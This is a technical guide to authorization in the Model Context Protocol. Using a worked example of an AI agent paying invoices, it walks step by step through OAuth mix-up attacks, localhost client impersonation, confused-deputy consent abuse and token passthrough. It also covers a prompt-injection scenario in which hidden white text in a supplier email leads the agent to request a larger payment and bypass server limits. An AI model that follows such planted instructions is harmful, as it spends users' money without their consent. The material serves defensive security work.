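A legitimate server can also fail the comparison. In June 2026, pipada (2026) reported on Atlassian's forum that MCP's official Go software would not connect to Atlassian's server because the two issuer addresses did not match. The rule that they must match comes from an older OAuth standard, but not every client had enforced it. Lauber (2026) warned in *SEP-2468*, the proposal behind the July change on issuers, that upgrades might expose such mistakes.

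### User approval and the authorization code

Desk Agent now needs a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server. Here it uses the address of a document on its developer's website. It then generates a random secret, the code verifier, and computes a SHA-256 hash of it, the code challenge. Anyone can compute the hash from the secret, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the secret. Desk Agent stores the verifier, the expected issuer and a random `state` value in one record, then opens the bookkeeper's browser at this address (with line breaks added and special characters left unencoded):

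```text
https://login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://deskagent.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=invoices:read payments:create
  &resource=https://accounting.example/mcp
  &state=(a random value)
  &code_challenge=(the hash of the verifier)
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The authorization server compares `redirect_uri` with the addresses on file for this client. If it accepted any address, an attacker could send the bookkeeper a link that leads to the real login page but delivers the result to the attacker. The bookkeeper logs in, reads which program wants which permissions, and approves. The authorization server then redirects the browser to Desk Agent:

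```text
http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=(the authorization code)
  &state=(the same random value)
  &iss=https://login.example
```

Desk Agent discards the reply if `state` differs from its record, since the reply would then belong to some request it did not make. It also compares `iss` with the recorded issuer. If both match, it trades the code for a token in a direct request, without the browser:

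```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=(the authorization code)
&code_verifier=(the random secret)
&client_id=https://deskagent.example/client.json
&resource=https://accounting.example/mcp
```

The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. This check is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects against theft of the authorization code. The code passes through the browser, so a thief might find it in a log or the browser's history. But Desk Agent doesn't send the verifier until this request, and the code can't be exchanged for a token without it.

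Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a client to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support. A server without PKCE might ignore the challenge and accept the code from anyone, and the client would have no way to detect this.

### Why PKCE does not stop a mix-up attack

PKCE depends on the client sending the verifier to the right authorization server. In a mix-up attack, the client sends both the code and the verifier to the attacker.

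Suppose the bookkeeper also connects Desk Agent to a free exchange-rate server that an attacker runs. Its metadata correctly names the attacker's own authorization server, `https://login.rates.example`. The attack then takes five steps:

1. Desk Agent records `https://login.rates.example` as the expected issuer and opens the browser there.
2. The attacker's page immediately redirects the browser to `https://login.example`, the real authorization server for the accounts. It copies Desk Agent's client ID, `state` and code challenge but changes the scope and resource to those of the accounting server.
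3. The bookkeeper sees a genuine approval page with Desk Agent's name on it, and approves.
4. The real authorization server sends the code to Desk Agent. The `state` value matches, so Desk Agent believes the code came from the exchange-rate login.
5. Desk Agent sends the code and the verifier to the attacker's token endpoint. The attacker forwards both to the real one and receives a token for the accounting server.

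An attentive bookkeeper might wonder at step 3 why an exchange-rate service needs permission to make payments. Nothing else in the first five steps looks wrong. The verifier is correct, and the token has the right audience because the attacker requested that audience.

The attacker can redeem the code this easily because a desktop program like Desk Agent has no secret to present. A web application may have one, but Fett's *Mix-Up, Revisited* describes a variant that works even then. The attacker starts a second login at the same application and copies its code challenge into the victim's request. The victim's code then matches the verifier that the application holds for the attacker's login. The attacker inserts the code into that login, and the application redeems it with its own secret. The attacker has to do this in real time and can't collect codes to use later.

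The `iss` value exposes the mix-up at step 4. The real authorization server puts its own address in the reply, but Desk Agent expected `https://login.rates.example`, so Desk Agent must reject the reply without sending the code anywhere. The comparison is exact, so even an extra slash at the end causes a rejection. *RFC 9207* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett), the standard that defines `iss`, acknowledges that nothing protects the value against tampering in the browser. It argues that no such protection is needed, because an attacker who could alter the reply could also read the code in it without a mix-up.

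Another OAuth defence is for the client to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber explains that this doesn't suit MCP's preferred way of registering clients, because one fixed document would have to list an address for every authorization server the client might ever use.

MCP's defence against mix-ups still has a gap. Clients must check `iss` when it is present, but authorization servers are only recommended, not required, to send it. If a reply has no `iss`, the client checks whether the authorization server's metadata lists support for it, and continues if it does not. In a mix-up, the client has read the attacker's metadata, and the attacker will leave that entry out. So even if Desk Agent's developers followed all the rules, the bookkeeper is safe only if `https://login.example` sends `iss`. A later revision of MCP is expected to make sending it mandatory.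 Until then, a firm that runs its own authorization server should check that the server sends `iss`.

### The first call and the token's audience

With the token in hand, Desk Agent can repeat its request. A call to look up the supplier's invoice looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: accounting.example
Authorization: Bearer (the access token)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
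Mcp-Name: read_invoice
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "2291" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The accounting server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and intended for the accounting server. This last check, the audience check, stops a server that receives a token from using it on another server. Suppose the firm's mail server uses the same authorization server. Desk Agent sends the mail server a valid token for the bookkeeper with every call, so someone who broke into the mail server could copy that token and present it to the accounting server. If the accounting server checked only the signature and expiry date, it would accept the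 token.

To defend against this, Desk Agent puts the accounting server's address in the `resource` parameter of both the authorization request and the token request, so that the authorization server can write that address into the token as its audience. The accounting server then refuses any token with a different audience. Dissanayaka describes audience confusion as the most common exploit in production.

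MCP requires clients to send `resource` even to authorization servers that do not support it, which may ignore it and issue the same kind of token for every service. The accounting server must still confirm that a token is meant for it, and should refuse a token that contains nothing to confirm this.

An audience check doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen accounting token at the accounting server, so access tokens should be short-lived. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens so the user doesn't have to log in repeatedly. For programs like Desk Agent that can't store a secret securely, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it, so a stolen copy may soon stop working.

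### Three ways to register a client

The authorization server needs the client's name to show on the approval page and a redirect address where it can send the authorization code. MCP has three ways to supply them.

| | Pre-registration | Client ID Metadata Document | Dynamic Client Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the client ID | A person registers the client beforehand | The client uses the address of a document on its developer's website | The authorization server creates an ID on request |
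| Records at the authorization server | Usually one per application | None, apart from cached copies | Typically one per installation |
| Use with another authorization server | New registration | Same ID | New registration |
| Status in July 2026 | First choice where it exists | Recommended for parties with no prior relationship | Deprecated |

**Pre-registration** suits a firm that uses one host with a few known servers. An administrator can approve the client once and refuse all others. Pre-registration doesn't work for a host whose users may connect to any server they find, because the developer can't register with every authorization server in advance.

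**Dynamic Client Registration** automates the same step. The client posts its details to the authorization server and receives a new ID. The Model Context Protocol blog lists the problems this caused. Desk Agent would register separately on a Windows laptop and on a Mac, so an administrator could find hundreds or thousands of records for one application. Anyone on the internet can write to the registration database, and could overload it. The authorization server has no safe way to notify a client that its ID has expired. The client supplies its own name, so a malicious program can register as "Desk Agent".

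**A Client ID Metadata Document** removes the registration step. The client ID is a web address, and the authorization server fetches the document there when the client first appears:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://deskagent.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Desk Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
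}
```

According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server must check that the `client_id` in the document matches the document's address and that the redirect address in the request is listed in the document. The server can also reject documents from domains it doesn't trust. An impostor can publish a document with the name "Desk Agent", but only on a domain the impostor controls.

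This method creates a risk for the authorization server, which fetches an address that a stranger supplied. An attacker could supply the address of an administration page on that server's internal network, so developers have to block such requests. The method also depends on an unfinished standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026). A new draft came out in July, but the MCP specification still refers to the first one.

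With the two methods that store credentials, the client must record which authorization server issued them. If the accounting server's metadata later names a different authorization server, perhaps because an intruder changed it, Desk Agent must not send its old credentials to the new server. Client ID metadata documents avoid this problem because the ID is public and works with any authorization server.

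### The limits of a metadata document on the user's own computer

The document above shows that whoever controls `deskagent.example` allows codes to go to port 3000 on `127.0.0.1`. That address, also known as localhost, always refers to the computer the browser is running on. Any program on the bookkeeper's computer can listen on that port if it is free.

A malicious program could therefore open the browser with Desk Agent's client ID and wait on port 3000 for the reply. The authorization server would fetch the genuine document, find the redirect address listed there, and show the name "Desk Agent". If the bookkeeper approved, the malicious program would receive the code. PKCE wouldn't help, because the malicious program started the login and created the verifier.

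A web application does not have this weakness because its redirect address is on its own domain, and the domain's certificate keeps others from receiving the authorization code. A desktop program could carry a secret key to identify itself, but anyone who installs the program can extract the key.

MCP requires the authorization server to display the host name of the redirect address and recommends an additional warning when a client has only localhost redirect addresses. The warning has limited use because the real Desk Agent triggers it too. Model Context Protocol's blog proposes that the developer's own servers log the user in and then issue a short-lived signed statement that the program is genuine. An impostor would have to break into those servers or get through their login. The blog also suggests that operating systems could one day verify that programs are genuine, which would make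 impersonation much harder.

The malicious program gains little from impersonating Desk Agent if it can already read Desk Agent's stored tokens. But if Desk Agent keeps its tokens in protected storage, or the bookkeeper has not yet connected the agent to the accounts, the false approval gives the program access it would otherwise lack.

### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

MCP had no authorization rules when it launched. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left clients and servers to agree on their own methods. Four later revisions gradually introduced the current authorization flow.

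| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 and PKCE; the MCP server can issue tokens itself; Dynamic Client Registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Separate role for the authorization server; protected resource metadata; `resource` parameter and audience check required |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents recommended; Dynamic Client Registration optional; clients must verify PKCE support |
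| July 2026 | Clients must check `iss` when present; stored credentials tied to their issuer; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

Under the March 2025 rules, a client looked for the login pages on the MCP server's own domain. The rules set default addresses, such as `/authorize` and `/token`, for servers without metadata (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The accounting server could have used an outside login service, but it would have had to act as an intermediary between that service and the client and issue its own tokens. In a summary published when the June revision came out, Parecki (2025) listed first that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins. The same revision required the `resource` parameter to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025).

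The November revision made it easier to connect to existing login systems. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists new support for OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard that is built on OAuth but keeps its metadata in a different standard location. The July revision mostly tightened existing rules. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so Dynamic Client Registration should remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

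Publishing a revision does not update the servers already running. In January 2026, Stack Overflow noted that the June 2025 rules were still more widely implemented than those of November. For a firm with an older server, the consequences depend on which program performs each check:

- **Discovery** fails visibly. A server built to the March 2025 rules may have no protected resource metadata, and a current client then has to stop or use settings that someone entered by hand.
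- **The issuer check** takes place between the client and the authorization server. The firm can gain this protection by updating those two, even if the accounting server stays on the June 2025 rules.
- **The audience check** takes place in the MCP server. A server that lacks it will go on accepting other servers' tokens, whatever client the firm installs, until its developer adds the check.

The missing audience check is the most dangerous of these gaps because everything appears to work without it. Updating the client can also break a working connection. Lauber points out that some hosts do not yet pass `iss` from the browser's reply to the software that checks it. If the authorization server's metadata indicates that replies include `iss`, an updated client will reject every login until the host's developer fixes this.

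### What a valid connection leaves undecided

The bookkeeper gave Desk Agent permission to read invoices and create payments before it had read invoice 2291, including the amount and the supplier's account number. As Dissanayaka notes, OAuth records consent only once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never imagined. The accounting server can check on each call that the permission is still valid, but the token doesn't show whether the bookkeeper wants this particular payment, or whether the payment is sensible or harmless.

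### Test: present a token issued for another server

A firm can test the audience check by sending the accounting server two tokens from the same authorization server, one issued for the accounting server and one for a different server, such as mail. Both tokens should be unexpired, belong to the same test user and, if possible, have the same scopes. Otherwise the accounting server might reject the mail token because of its expiry, user or scopes, without checking its audience.

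The tester first sends the `read_invoice` request above with the accounting token, which should return the invoice. The tester then changes only the token and sends the request again. The accounting server must reply with a 401 and no invoice data.

If the accounting server returns the invoice in response to a mail token, anyone who obtains such a token can read the firm's accounts and, with the right scope, pay from them. The server also fails the test if it replies with a 403, which means that the token lacks a permission. That reply suggests that the server accepted the token as its own and might accept another mail token with broader scopes. If the authorization server puts the same audience in mail and accounting tokens, the accounting server cannot tell them apart by audience, and the firm needs to fix the authorization server before connecting the agent.

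## Authenticating the MCP server to the services behind it

When Desk Agent calls `create_payment`, the accounting server checks the agent's token, but the bank moves the money. The accounting server must therefore also authenticate, as a client of the bank's payment interface at `https://api.bank.example`. Many remote MCP servers also connect to outside services. Zhou and colleagues tested the login flows of 119 remote MCP servers, and 81 of them obtained access to an outside service on the user's behalf.

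The bank can apply its own rules and keep a useful log only if the request identifies both the user it is made for and the program that sent it. MCP lets the server's developers choose the method but forbids forwarding the client's token. According to Model Context Protocol, the server may act as an OAuth client of the downstream service, using a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

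### Why the server must not forward the client's token

Forwarding the client's token is called token passthrough. It appeals to developers because they only have to copy a header from one request to the next. But it can't work if each service accepts only tokens meant for itself. For an accounting server to forward a client's token to a bank, one of them has to accept a token meant for the other.

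If the token is meant for the bank, Desk Agent can send it to the bank directly. If the accounting server limits each payment to €5,000, an agent that can make web requests could bypass that limit. The supplier email with white text could lead it to request the €9,800 directly from the bank. Model Context Protocol lists rate limits, request validation and traffic monitoring among the controls that clients can bypass this way. A limit of 20 payments a day, for example, has no effect on requests that never reach the accounting server.

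Passthrough also makes the logs on both sides less reliable. The accounting server may be unable to read a token meant for the bank, in which case it can't identify which MCP client is calling. The bank may record the bookkeeper or Desk Agent as the source of a request that the accounting server sent. If a payment goes to the wrong account, investigators can't easily determine which program supplied the account number.

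Some developers consider the ban too strict. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 argues that company gateways routinely check a token's issuer, audience and expiry time and then forward it, and asks why anyone would trust an MCP server with user data but not with tokens. One reason is that a token lets the server make further calls until it expires, while the data from one call does not. This only partly answers the question, because a server that stores its own tokens for the bank can make further calls too.

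The stronger reason is the token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for. In peteski22's example, the gateway checks that the token was issued for the service behind it, and so accepts a token that wasn't issued for the gateway itself. This can be safe when one company runs both and blocks every other route to the service. An MCP host connects to servers from many companies, so it can't rely on that arrangement.

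peteski22's practical complaints are harder to dismiss. A scheduled job can't open a browser to log in at the bank, and a company network may block its servers from reaching the bank's login page. peteski22 proposes a separate field in each MCP request for a downstream credential. This would give each service a token with the correct audience, but Desk Agent would still hold a token for the bank and could still go around the accounting server.

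### How an earlier consent can cover a new client

A server can use separate tokens and still let an attacker in. The flaw affects MCP proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to another company's service and use a single identity there. Suppose the accounting server and its login service work like this: they send the bookkeeper to the bank to log in and rely on the bank's answer. Model Context Protocol gives four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work:

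- The accounting server uses one fixed client ID at the bank, whichever MCP client the user has.
- New MCP clients can register themselves with the accounting server.
- The bank's login page stores the user's approval in a browser cookie and doesn't ask again.
- The accounting server doesn't ask the user to approve each new MCP client before sending the browser to the bank.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

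1. The bookkeeper connects Desk Agent. The bank asks whether the accounting server may make payments, the bookkeeper approves, and the bank sets its cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the accounting server, giving `https://attacker.example/callback` as the redirect address, and sends the bookkeeper a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The bookkeeper clicks the link. The accounting server redirects the browser to the bank under its usual client ID.
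4. The bank recognises the cookie, skips the approval page and returns a code to the accounting server.
5. The accounting server finishes the login by sending an authorization code of its own to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now call `create_payment` as the bookkeeper.

The attacker created the PKCE verifier and registered the redirect address, so neither check stops the attack. The bank has also followed its rules, since the bookkeeper did approve the accounting server and the bank can't tell that a different client is now behind it. The accounting server is the confused deputy, because it uses the bookkeeper's authority on behalf of the attacker.

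Per-client consent can prevent this attack. Before redirecting the user to the bank, the accounting server shows its own approval page with the MCP client's name, the bank permissions it requests and its redirect address. The server records each approval under both the user and the client ID. The attacker's client has no recorded approval, so the bookkeeper sees the approval page, which shows that access would go to `attacker.example`, and can refuse. The redirect address is the most important detail on the page because the attacker can give the client any name.

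The server also has to prevent anyone from forging or skipping the approval page. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* describes a library that stores the login request on the server and gives the page a single-use identifier, which it ties to the user's browser with a cookie. A forged form can't replace the client or the redirect address, because neither comes from the form. The server starts the login at the outside provider only after the user approves.

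MCP deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in July 2026 but warns that the attack still applies to proxies. Client ID Metadata Documents alone wouldn't prevent it, since an attacker can publish one that lists the attacker's redirect address.

Zhou and colleagues found another way to misdirect a code on the second hop. While the user is at the outside login page, the MCP server has to keep track of which client is waiting for the result. Of the 81 servers that used outside services, 40 put this information in the `state` value that travels through the browser. Seven servers accepted a changed redirect address in `state` without checking it. On one of these, which managed databases, an attacker could take a genuine login request, change the address and send the link to a victim. Once the victim approved, the server would forward the code to the attacker. A server can avoid this by sending only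 a random `state` value and keeping the address in its own records.

In another 12 cases, the server required PKCE from the MCP client but left it out of its own request to the outside service. A firm that tests only the first login would miss this. The researchers' tests required servers with open registration, so these numbers don't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

### Three ways to pay the same invoice

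To pay the invoice, the accounting server can authenticate with one shared service account, a stored token for each user, or a new token obtained by token exchange. To compare these options, suppose the firm also has a payroll account with €150,000. Only the payroll manager may pay from that account, and only the bookkeeper may pay from the €80,000 supplier account. Both use the accounting server.

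With a shared service account, the accounting server uses a single credential of its own to pay from both accounts. When Desk Agent pays invoice 2291, the bank logs a €1,240 payment by the accounting server, with no record of the bookkeeper. The bank can't stop the bookkeeper from using the payroll account because it doesn't know who made the request. The accounting server has to enforce that rule itself, and one bug could let the bookkeeper's agent pay from payroll. An intruder who steals the credential can spend all €230,000, even if neither employee is using the server.

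peteski22 points out that the official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers could each start with one fixed credential, and takes this as evidence that vendors can't follow MCP's guidance. But the specification tells local servers to take their credentials from the environment. If each user runs a separate copy with a personal key, the credential isn't shared, and the downstream log can name its owner. The problem begins when a firm puts one copy on its network for everyone. Even then, a shared account is reasonable if every user may see the same data, such as public exchange rates.

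With stored tokens, the bookkeeper logs in at the bank once and approves the accounting server, which keeps the token. For invoice 2291, the server sends this stored token to the bank. The bank can now refuse a payment from the payroll account. Its log can name both the bookkeeper and the accounting server if the token includes the server's client ID and the bank records it.

But the server now holds a token for everyone who has connected. If both employees have connected, an intruder can again spend €230,000, even while the payroll manager is on holiday. The server must also choose the right token for each call. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, which found that MCP servers commonly reuse cached authorization regardless of who is calling. If the accounting server did this, the payroll manager could log in first, and the bookkeeper's agent could then pay with the payroll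 manager's token. The bank would record the payment under the payroll manager's name instead of the bookkeeper's.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange avoids storing tokens for absent users. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a server can trade the token it received for one that is valid at a downstream service. Assume for now that the bank accepts tokens from `https://login.example`. The accounting server sends this request (with special characters left unencoded):

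```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Authorization: Basic (the accounting server's ID and secret)
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

resource=https://api.bank.example
&scope=payments:create
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(the token that Desk Agent sent)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(a token that identifies the accounting server)
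&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The subject token represents the bookkeeper, for whom the accounting server is acting. The actor token represents the accounting server. If the authorization server agrees to the exchange, it can issue a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "exp": "(one minute after issue)",
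  "sub": "bookkeeper@firm.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": { "sub": "https://accounting.example/mcp" }
}
```

The `act` entry names the program acting for the user, so the bank's log can show that the accounting server paid €1,240 on the bookkeeper's behalf. The new token also omits `invoices:read`, which Desk Agent's token had and the bank doesn't need.

The actor token is optional, but without it the accounting server receives a token that identifies only the bookkeeper, and the bank can't tell the server from the person. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and call it delegation when the server keeps its own identity. Even a request with an actor token doesn't guarantee an `act` entry, because the authorization server decides what to issue, so a firm should check the token it receives.

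The authorization server should also require the accounting server to authenticate, as it does here with an ID and a secret. Otherwise anyone who steals a token could trade it for tokens to other services. An optional `may_act` entry in the bookkeeper's token can name the program allowed to act for the bookkeeper, so the authorization server can check that the request comes from that program.

Requesting a separate token for each service is safer. If the accounting server lists two scopes and two services in one token request, the request covers both scopes at both services.

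An `act` entry can contain another `act` entry, so a token can also record that Desk Agent acted before the accounting server did. The bank can log this, but the standard requires it to base its decision only on the token's top-level entries and the current actor. A bank that wanted lower limits for payments started by AI agents would have to base them on another entry.

An intruder who breaks into the accounting server can exchange only the user tokens that arrive or that the server still has. If only the bookkeeper calls during the break-in, the intruder can reach the €80,000 but not payroll. As long as the authorization server requires a user token for every exchange, the intruder cannot get a token for the payroll manager with the server's own secret alone. The firm can also stop further exchanges by disabling the accounting server at `login.example`, and existing bank tokens will soon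 expire.

| | Shared service account | Stored token for each user | Token exchange with both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's log for invoice 2291 | Accounting server | Bookkeeper, and the accounting server if the bank records its client ID | Bookkeeper, with the accounting server as actor |
| Who separates the two accounts | Accounting server | Bank | Bank |
| What an intruder in the server can use | One credential for both accounts | Tokens of everyone who has connected | Tokens of people who call during the break-in |
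| Most the intruder could spend | €230,000 | €230,000 | €80,000 if only the bookkeeper calls |

The advantage of token exchange shrinks when an agent works for hours after the user has left. The authorization server may issue a refresh token for such cases, and the accounting server must then protect a long-lived credential again. Cancelling the original token also doesn't necessarily cancel a token already obtained by exchanging it.

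Token exchange also requires the bank to trust the authorization server that issues the new token. A firm can arrange this for its own internal services, but probably not for an outside bank with its own login system. For now, storing a bank token for each user is more realistic.

### Tying a token to a key

Each of these methods can use either bearer tokens or sender-constrained tokens, which require the sender to prove that it holds a private key. The sender usually does this with DPoP or mutual TLS.

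With DPoP, the client creates a key pair and signs a short proof when it requests a token. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. For every later request, the client signs a new proof. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify its contents, which for a payment would look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "(a unique identifier)",
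  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": "(the time of signing)",
  "ath": "(a hash of the access token)"
}
```

The bank checks the signature, the time, the method and address of the request, and the hash of the token. It also checks that the key in the proof is the one tied to the token. Someone who copies only the token from a log file can't create a valid proof.

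The DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, which contains the amount and account number, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect them. This matters more on the first hop, because Desk Agent sends all its tool calls to the same address with the same method. A proof signed for `read_invoice` would also be valid for a `create_payment` call. A thief who captured both the token and the proof might therefore use them to make a payment during the short period when the server accepts the proof. The server can prevent this by recording each `jti` value and rejecting repeats.

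Mutual TLS ties the token to a certificate that the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection. This suits the second hop, where the operators of the accounting server and the bank can install certificates. Fett and colleagues think mutual TLS fits browser applications poorly, partly because browsers make client certificates awkward to use. They think DPoP suits programs on a user's device, which often have protected storage for keys.

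Sender constraint also makes token passthrough fail. If Desk Agent's token is tied to Desk Agent's key, the accounting server can't use it at the bank or the mail server. Fett and colleagues call sender constraint more robust than audience checks, which many organisations have found cumbersome. MCP requires audience checks anyway, and a firm that can also use sender constraint is still protected if one of the two fails.

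Neither method stops a misled agent. If the supplier's white text leads the model to request a payment of €9,800, Desk Agent signs the request with its own valid key, and every check on the key and token succeeds. Fett and colleagues leave a similar attack out of DPoP's scope, in which malicious code running inside a browser application uses the application's key without stealing it. Prompt injection is easier than this because the attacker doesn't have to run any code. To stop a misled agent, its permissions must be limited, as in Hagverdiyev's experiment.

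An intruder who controls the accounting server can likewise sign requests with its key. If hardware prevents the key from leaving the machine, removing the intruder mostly ends their access. They may still have proofs they signed with future dates, but the bank can make those useless by requiring each proof to contain a recent random value that the bank chose.

### Standards still in progress

The accounting server may consist of several programs, such as one that receives tool calls, one that looks up invoices and one that prepares payments. If they pass the user's access token to one another, a break-in at any of them exposes it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes replacing the access token inside such a system. A central service takes the incoming access token and issues a signed token for one transaction, usually valid for minutes or less.

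For invoice 2291, this token could contain the bookkeeper's identity, the supplier's account number and the amount of €1,240. Each program checks the signature before acting, so if an intruder in the invoice program raised the amount, the payment program would detect the change. But if a misled agent originally requested €9,800, the signed token would contain that amount. Transaction tokens also work only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, so the accounting server would still need another credential for the bank.

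The draft comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the OAuth standards. The working group's final review of version 8 was due to end on 10 April (IETF, 2026), and version 11 followed on 30 July. As of 21 August, the draft had the working group's consensus but still needed a write-up. The group aimed to send it to the IETF's approving body in December 2026, so publication as a standard this year looks unlikely.

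A separate standard for carrying a user's identity and authorization from one organisation's domain to another is further along. By June it had final approval and was waiting for publication, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026). It could help where the bank and the firm don't share an authorization server, though the bank would still have to adopt the standard and agree to trust the firm's tokens.

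There is less agreement on how to name the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards include the `act` entry but don't define a consistent way to use it across token types or to indicate what kind of actor it names. The April version of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed two new fields, `actor` for the agent and `principal` for the person or system that started it. Both are individual proposals. Until one is widely adopted, a firm with several downstream services may have to read the agent's name from a different place in each log.

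Sender constraint isn't yet a standard part of MCP. The July 2026 rules from Model Context Protocol (2026) build on OAuth's standard for bearer tokens, so a firm can't assume that a given host and server support DPoP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes key-bound tokens for MCP and several other protocols, but it is an individual draft with its own design and would not add DPoP to MCP. MCP doesn't control the second hop, between the accounting server and the bank, so those two can use DPoP or mutual TLS as soon as both support it.

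### Workflow identifiers and the users they belong to

Some tasks take several calls. The bookkeeper's agent might open a payment batch, add invoice 2291 and later submit the batch. MCP no longer has sessions, so the accounting server returns an identifier such as `batch-118`, and the agent includes it as an ordinary argument in the next call. The server uses the identifier to find the stored batch, and perhaps the bank token that goes with it.

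This creates a risk of hijacking. Suppose another user of the server guesses `batch-118` and submits it with their own valid token. If the server checks only that the token is valid and the batch exists, it will pay from the bookkeeper's account. The bank will receive the bookkeeper's token and log the payment under the bookkeeper's name, so its log won't show the mistake.

The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of such an identifier as authentication. It recommends storing each batch under both the user's ID and the identifier, and taking the user's ID from the verified token, not from client input. A call from another user with the same identifier then finds no batch. Long random identifiers and expiry times make guessing harder, but they don't replace this check, because the model repeats the identifier in later calls and it may end up in logs or in a message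 to someone else.

Even this check doesn't protect users from their own misled agents. If the bookkeeper has two open batches, planted text could make the agent submit the wrong one, and the check would pass because both batches belong to the bookkeeper.

### Test: read the downstream log

A firm can test the second hop by making one harmless call and checking what the bank records. A test user asks Desk Agent to read an account balance or make a payment in the bank's test system. The tester notes the time and finds the matching entry in the bank's log. The entry, together with the token's decoded contents if the bank can provide them, should show:

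- an audience that identifies the bank's payment interface
- the test user as the person for whom the request was made
- the accounting server as the program that sent it, either in `act` or as the client ID

The tester immediately repeats the call as a second user through the same running server. The new entry must show the second user's name. If it still shows the first user's name, the server is reusing cached authorization, and the firm should disconnect it until the developer fixes the fault. If both entries show only the accounting server's name, the server is using a shared account, and the bank can't apply separate rules to each person.

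Finally, the tester sends Desk Agent's token directly to the bank, which must reject it with a 401. If the bank accepts it, the agent can bypass the accounting server and any limits the firm sets there.

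## Granting access through a company's identity provider, and to agents without a user

In the login flow described so far, each employee decides which servers an agent may use. A company with 2,000 employees and twelve servers could have 24,000 such decisions, with no single place to review or cancel them. Most companies of that size already have an identity provider, a service such as Okta that signs employees in to their work applications. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an optional MCP extension, moves the decision to the identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable.

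### From sign-in to access token

Suppose the firm's identity provider is at `https://id.firm.example`, and an outside vendor runs both the accounting server and its authorization server, `https://login.example`. The firm's employees already sign in to the vendor's software through the identity provider, so the vendor trusts the provider's signature. An administrator has approved Desk Agent and the accounting server for the finance group.

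EMA rests on an IETF draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, which recommends the method only for clients that can authenticate with a secret or key of their own. A desktop program can't keep one safe, so suppose the bookkeeper now uses a hosted version of Desk Agent, whose key stays on the developer's servers. The flow has five steps:

1. The bookkeeper signs in to Desk Agent through the identity provider. Desk Agent receives and stores an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in.
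2. Desk Agent sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests access to the accounting server.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to Desk Agent, then applies the firm's policy, which may depend on the bookkeeper's groups, role and method of login. If the policy allows the request, it returns an identity assertion grant, or ID-JAG.
4. Desk Agent presents the ID-JAG to `https://login.example`, which checks it and returns an access token.
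5. Desk Agent calls the accounting server with the access token, as before.

The request in step 2 is a form of token exchange (with client authentication left out and special characters unencoded):

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: id.firm.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

audience=https://login.example
&resource=https://accounting.example/mcp
&scope=invoices:read payments:create
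&subject_token=(the ID token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
```

The ID-JAG that comes back contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://id.firm.example",
  "sub": "(the bookkeeper's identifier)",
  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "client_id": "https://deskagent.example/hosted.json",
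  "resource": "https://accounting.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "jti": "(a unique identifier)",
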